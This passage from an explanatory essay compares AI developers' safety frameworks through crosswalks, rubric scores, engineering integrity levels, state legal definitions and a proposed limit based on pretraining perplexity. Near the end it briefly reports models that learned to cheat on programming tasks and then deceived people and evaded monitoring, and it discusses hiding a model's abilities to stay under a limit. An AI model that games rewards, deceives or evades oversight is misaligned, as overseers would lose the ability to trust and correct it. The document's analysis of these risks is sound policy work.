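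The case is weaker for an estimate such as "about twice", where readers have to rely on METR's expert judgment of documents they cannot see themselves. That is still better than relying on Anthropic's word alone, because METR chose its own methods and published its doubts. A second reviewer who could examine the same unredacted evidence without needing the company's consent would be better still. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, can demand an outside audit of its risk reports, but The Next Web reported in August that it had not done so. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

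## Mapping tables, scoring rubrics and shared measures

METR's pilot gave four companies a common vocabulary for one project. A more lasting vocabulary can come from pairing existing terms, scoring documents against a list of criteria, setting definitions in standards or laws, or agreeing on a single number to measure.

### Crosswalks

A crosswalk is a table that pairs the categories of one scheme with those of another. Librarians use crosswalks to search catalogues that have different subject headings. In 2009 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published a set of labels for such pairs:

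- **Exact match:** people can use the two categories interchangeably for almost any purpose.
- **Close match:** they can do so for some purposes.
- **Broader match:** the other scheme's category includes this one and more.
- **Narrower match:** the other scheme's category covers only part of this one.

In its catalogue of twelve safety frameworks, METR lists the risks that each framework covers. Some of its entries can serve as a small crosswalk, starting from OpenAI's categories:

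| OpenAI's category | Other company's category | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Microsoft: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Broader |
| Biological and chemical | G42: biological threats | Narrower |
| Cybersecurity | Amazon: offensive cyber operations | Close |

The labels show which claims carry over. If Microsoft established that a model poses no severe risk in its weapons category, it would follow that the model poses none from biological or chemical weapons, as long as both companies mean the same thing by "severe". But if Microsoft found a severe risk in its category, the danger might be nuclear, so nothing would follow about OpenAI's biological and chemical category. In general, a claim that there is no risk carries over from a broader category to a narrower one, and a claim that there is a risk carries over in the other direction, but neither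 is guaranteed to carry over when the categories are only a close match.

Close matches also cause errors when people chain them. The next table shows three thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, as METR quoted them in December 2025. Microsoft's Critical level has a second criterion, which concerns experts.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help leads to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Known biological or chemical threats |
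| Meta, outcome 1 | Actors of low and moderate skill | Known weapons of medium impact |
| Microsoft, Critical | Actors of low skill | Known weapons, developed and delivered |

Chaining close matches between companies' thresholds can put a model at the wrong level. OpenAI's High threshold closely matches Meta's, because both concern non-experts and known weapons, and Meta's closely matches Microsoft's Critical for much the same reason. But Microsoft treats someone with a scientific or technical education as medium-skilled, and puts significant help for such a person with a known weapon at its own High level. A model that helps science graduates but nobody less trained would be High for both companies, whereas the chain would put it at Microsoft's Critical, one level too high.

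The error arises because each match relies on a different part of Meta's wording. Suppose three categories contain ten incidents each, and each category shares eight incidents with the next. The first and third categories may share only six. Each further step lowers the guaranteed overlap by two, so after five steps the first and last categories may share no incidents. The Consortium's standard lets users chain exact matches but not close ones, to avoid such compound errors. Chaining is safer when each category lies wholly inside the next, because the first then lies inside the last, although the last may be too broad to be of much use.

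### Catalogues

METR's catalogue compares each company's framework with a list of nine common elements rather than with another framework. All twelve companies describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a process for updating the framework. Eleven describe how they protect model weights from theft, nine set capability thresholds, and seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing.

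METR quotes the companies under each heading, so readers can compare the original wordings. The counts lose most of this detail, and two companies with the same nine ticks could have made very different promises. OpenAI and xAI both count as having capability thresholds, but OpenAI says it does not release a model that reaches its High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, while xAI outlines thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". The "Accountability" heading covers both a company's internal checks and oversight by outsiders.

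A catalogue also goes out of date. METR listed cyber operations among the risks in Anthropic's framework, which was correct for version 2.2 but not for version 3.4.

### What a score measures

Unlike a count, a score can reflect how well a company does something. In December 2025, researchers scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats risks, and who is responsible. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

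The researchers also calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. If the weighted scores simply add up, the best scores from other companies exceeded Anthropic's by a total of 20 percentage points on the criteria where Anthropic was not the best. A framework with a higher total is therefore not necessarily better on every criterion.

Such a score measures how well a document fits the rubric. It would stay the same if the company released a far more dangerous model under the same framework, and a company with strong safeguards could score badly because it described them vaguely. Showing that the scores also measure safety would require evidence that higher-scoring companies have fewer serious incidents or safeguards that perform better in outside tests, and twelve companies with different products are a small sample for that.

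A low score therefore does not contradict a developer's claim that its model is safe, but the reasons for the score may weaken the claim. The researchers found commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept them. This vagueness is a serious objection if a developer's only argument is that it followed its framework, but a much weaker one if the developer also publishes good test results.

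The choice of rubric also matters, because rules that suit a nuclear plant, whose designers know what it is for, may suit a general-purpose model less well. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five frameworks with international risk-management standards, without scoring them, and found gaps in both.

| Subject | International standards | Safety frameworks |
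|---|---|---|
| Deciding when a risk matters | Criteria for judging the significance of a risk | Mostly thresholds for what a model can do |
| Responsibility | Top management is accountable, and a separate body oversees it | Varies, for example a named officer or an advisory group |
| Serious incidents | General standards do not explicitly cover reporting them | Some companies have reporting channels |
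| Testing by outsiders | Rarely included | Included by some companies |
| Updates | Reviews typically every few years | More frequent |

The row on deciding when a risk matters is the most important for comparing claims. In the standards, risk combines a harm's severity and its likelihood. Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks often leave the link from test results to severity and likelihood implicit. They recommend that developers state this link and keep it consistent across levels, so that readers can compare thresholds as levels of risk. That would supply the missing bridge principles, but developers would have to estimate likelihoods, and nobody can do that well for biological attacks.

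### Integrity levels in older industries

Engineers have long used graded levels for equipment whose failure can kill people. Three of the best-known schemes are IEC 61508 for industrial equipment, ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft software.

| | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 | DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels, from least to most demanding | SIL 1, 2, 3, 4 | ASIL A, B, C, D | E, D, C, B, A |
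| What determines the level | How much a safety function has to reduce the risk | Severity of injury, exposure to the situation, and how well people can control it | The worst effect of a software fault on the aircraft and the people aboard |
| What the level requires | Limits on dangerous failures, and stricter development methods | Stricter development methods, and at the higher levels limits on hardware failures | More checks on the software, more of them independent |

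The schemes share the general idea that a worse hazard calls for more rigorous work, but they use the same letters for different levels. D is the highest level for a car and the second lowest for aircraft software.

The car and aircraft standards also grade different things. ISO 26262 rates severity from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4 and difficulty of control from 1 to 3. Its table of levels is equivalent to adding these ratings, with a total of 10 giving ASIL D, 9 C, 8 B and 7 A. A fault that could kill people in everyday driving and leave the driver helpless gets 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, or ASIL D. If the fault is dangerous only in a situation drivers seldom meet, the exposure rating falls to 2 and the total to 8, or ASIL B. The level for aircraft software depends on the severity of the outcome, so software whose failure could destroy the aircraft does not normally drop from Level A just because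 the dangerous situation is rare.

Engineers often treat ASIL D as roughly equivalent to SIL 3, but comparing them by target failure rate puts ASIL D one level higher. For a safety function in continuous use, SIL 3 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours, and SIL 4 requires fewer than one per 100 million. The usual target for random hardware failures at ASIL D is also fewer than one per 100 million hours, the same figure as SIL 4.

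DO-178C lists objectives that software developers have to meet, such as showing that tests cover every requirement. There are 71 for Level A, 69 for B, 62 for C, 26 for D and none for E. The standard has no failure rate to convert, because software doesn't wear out and its faults are design mistakes that cause the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. Aviation regulators do set a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but it applies to the aircraft's systems and not to the software alone.

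AI developers could borrow from the aircraft scheme even though they can't estimate how often a model will contribute to a catastrophe. If two companies attached the same list of checks to a level, an outsider could check whether each had completed them. If a company said it had met all 60 objectives and a critic said it had skipped four, the two claims would contradict each other. Meeting every objective would not prove that the model was safe, just as Level A describes the work done on a piece of software and does not prove that the software has no faults.

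### Definitions in law

California's Senate Bill 53 gives developers one term, "catastrophic risk," that they cannot redefine when they report to the state. Besides the cutoffs of 50 deaths or serious injuries and a billion dollars in damage, the definition requires that the risk be foreseeable and material, that the model contribute materially to the harm, and that the harm come from a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

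New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally used the term "critical harm" and a cutoff of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law and adopted the same cutoff of 50. If a developer tells either state that its model poses no catastrophic risk and a critic disagrees, they are disputing the same claim.

The conditions narrow the term in ways a summary can easily miss. A cyberattack that killed 60 people would count if the model carried it out unsupervised, but it would not count under that heading if a criminal directed every step. The words "single incident" narrow the term even more. If a model enabled 5,000 extra ransomware attacks at a cost of 4 million dollars each, the total would be 20 billion dollars, but no single attack would come near a billion. Anterola and colleagues dropped this condition when they adapted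 their reference of 1 billion dollars a year from the statute, so a model can exceed their figure without posing a catastrophic risk in the legal sense.

Other terms are still open to interpretation. The statute, for example, does not attach a probability to "foreseeable and material". Suppose two assessors agree that a model has a 1% chance of contributing to such an incident within a year. One treats anything above 0.1% as material and the other draws the line at 5%, so they give the state opposite answers. A court or regulator could decide which cutoff applies, but more testing of the model would not resolve the disagreement. Assessors could disagree in the same way about "expert-level" help and "meaningful" oversight.

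California's definition also excludes information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data). This exclusion works as a partial baseline. Other companies' models do not count as sources, so a model can still pose a catastrophic risk under the definition after competitors release equally helpful ones. The baseline can still move if, for example, someone publishes the same information on a website.

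The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by METR, requires companies that sign it to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond what the model can already do, so a developer whose model reaches the top tier has to define a higher one. These rules make it easier to check one company's claim, but two companies could comply with tiers set at completely different levels of capability.

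### The perplexity proposal

A single number could avoid most of these wording problems. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November that developers compare their models by perplexity, and published OpenAI's figures.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Testers can then show it new text and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens:

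loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values of both mean better prediction. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers would not cross until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

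The proposal is attractive mainly because two developers could make the same measurement. "Our model's loss is 0.75" has a definite meaning once the text and the unit are fixed. The number reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers loss a much better basis for limits than computing power alone, because a large part of recent progress comes from using that power more efficiently.

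### Making the numbers comparable

Companies divide text into tokens differently, so their published per-token figures are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models give the same probability to a passage, for a total loss of 120. If one company splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.75. With a common limit of 0.7, the second model would wrongly appear much closer to the limit.

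Dividing by characters instead of tokens gives 120 / 600 = 0.2 for both models. Such a simple and exact bridge principle between two companies' measurements is rare. It works only if both models read the same text and neither trained on it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared set of texts.

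Comparisons within one company can also go wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published graph may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of unseen text.

### What the loss leaves out

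Pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for good results. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to collaborate on shared measures. He values loss as a research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), one of these drawbacks is that a limit on pretraining would give companies an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems.

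OpenAI's older models show how much capability the loss can miss. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives these figures from Kaplan's reply, with capability scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

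A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Lorica attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz similarly says that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. Loss has since started to fall quickly again, so it may be a better guide to progress in 2026 than it was in 2024.

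Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a limit on perplexity could slow progress. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as at the frontier for such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit could cut the rate of progress by about half at most. Ivanov is not sure that it would hold, especially if a limit left companies with no other way to improve their models.

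Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning is about safety as well as speed. A model that learns from rewards may learn to earn them by cheating. According to 极客慢生活, Anthropic found in 2025 that models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and evade monitoring. If companies responded to a limit by relying more on this kind of training, their models could stay under the limit while becoming less trustworthy.

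### Gaming the number

A limit also gives companies a reason to make a capable model look worse at predicting text. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter "Z" gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity becomes infinite if the letter occurs in the test, although the model may be just as useful otherwise. Auditors would notice this, but a company could also train a model to predict several tokens at once, or on data that raises its measured loss, and it might be unclear whether that counted as cheating.

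The authors think that auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. A single published number would then no longer be enough for comparison, and outsiders would rely on auditors with privileged access, as they do with METR's reviews.

Even if nobody cheated, companies could keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force and then use them all at once when somebody relaxed or broke it, a problem Kaplan also raises. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to restrict research on algorithms too. They still support the proposal because they think an incomplete limit would slow progress somewhat and that companies could amend it later.

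Their argument is reasonable if companies treat the limit as one of several. It is much weaker if staying below the limit comes to count as evidence of safety, because a model can gain a lot of ability with no fall in loss, as o3 did. Pachocki's proposal does include "other measurements", and Larsen and colleagues report that he named its neglect of later training and the difficulty of comparing companies as challenges. He and Kaplan both accept that loss is informative and that developers need shared measures, but they disagree about how much a limit should depend on loss.

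There is also no direct mapping from perplexity to harm. Pachocki admits that he does not know which capabilities will appear at the next level of loss. So a claim that a model's loss is 0.69 cannot, on its own, contradict a claim that the model adds little to the damage from cyberattacks.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures instead: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These are closer to what people worry about, but harder to define consistently. One company might measure AI's share of research by lines of code and another by hours saved. Lorica thinks AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

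### A planned standards body

Somebody would have to choose the texts for a perplexity test, or decide what counts as research done by AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body that might do this. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies hope to launch it by early 2027, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported.

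Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the planned body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. It would be based on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They have not said how the body would enforce its standards.

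Common rules for tests and incident reports could make many claims comparable without requiring companies to agree on one measure of capability. If every member had to state the release condition, the harness and the number of attempts, a reader could see whether two results estimate the same thing. The body might also clarify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. But companies that write their own standards have a reason to choose terms their models already satisfy, and without penalties a member could keep using its own terms.

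The working group has not decided whether the body would test models itself, how it would divide that work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or which models count as "frontier". 李 reports that the first assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, although the standards might later apply to them if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear the body will become a barrier to competitors, especially those that release open models and would have little say in writing the standards.
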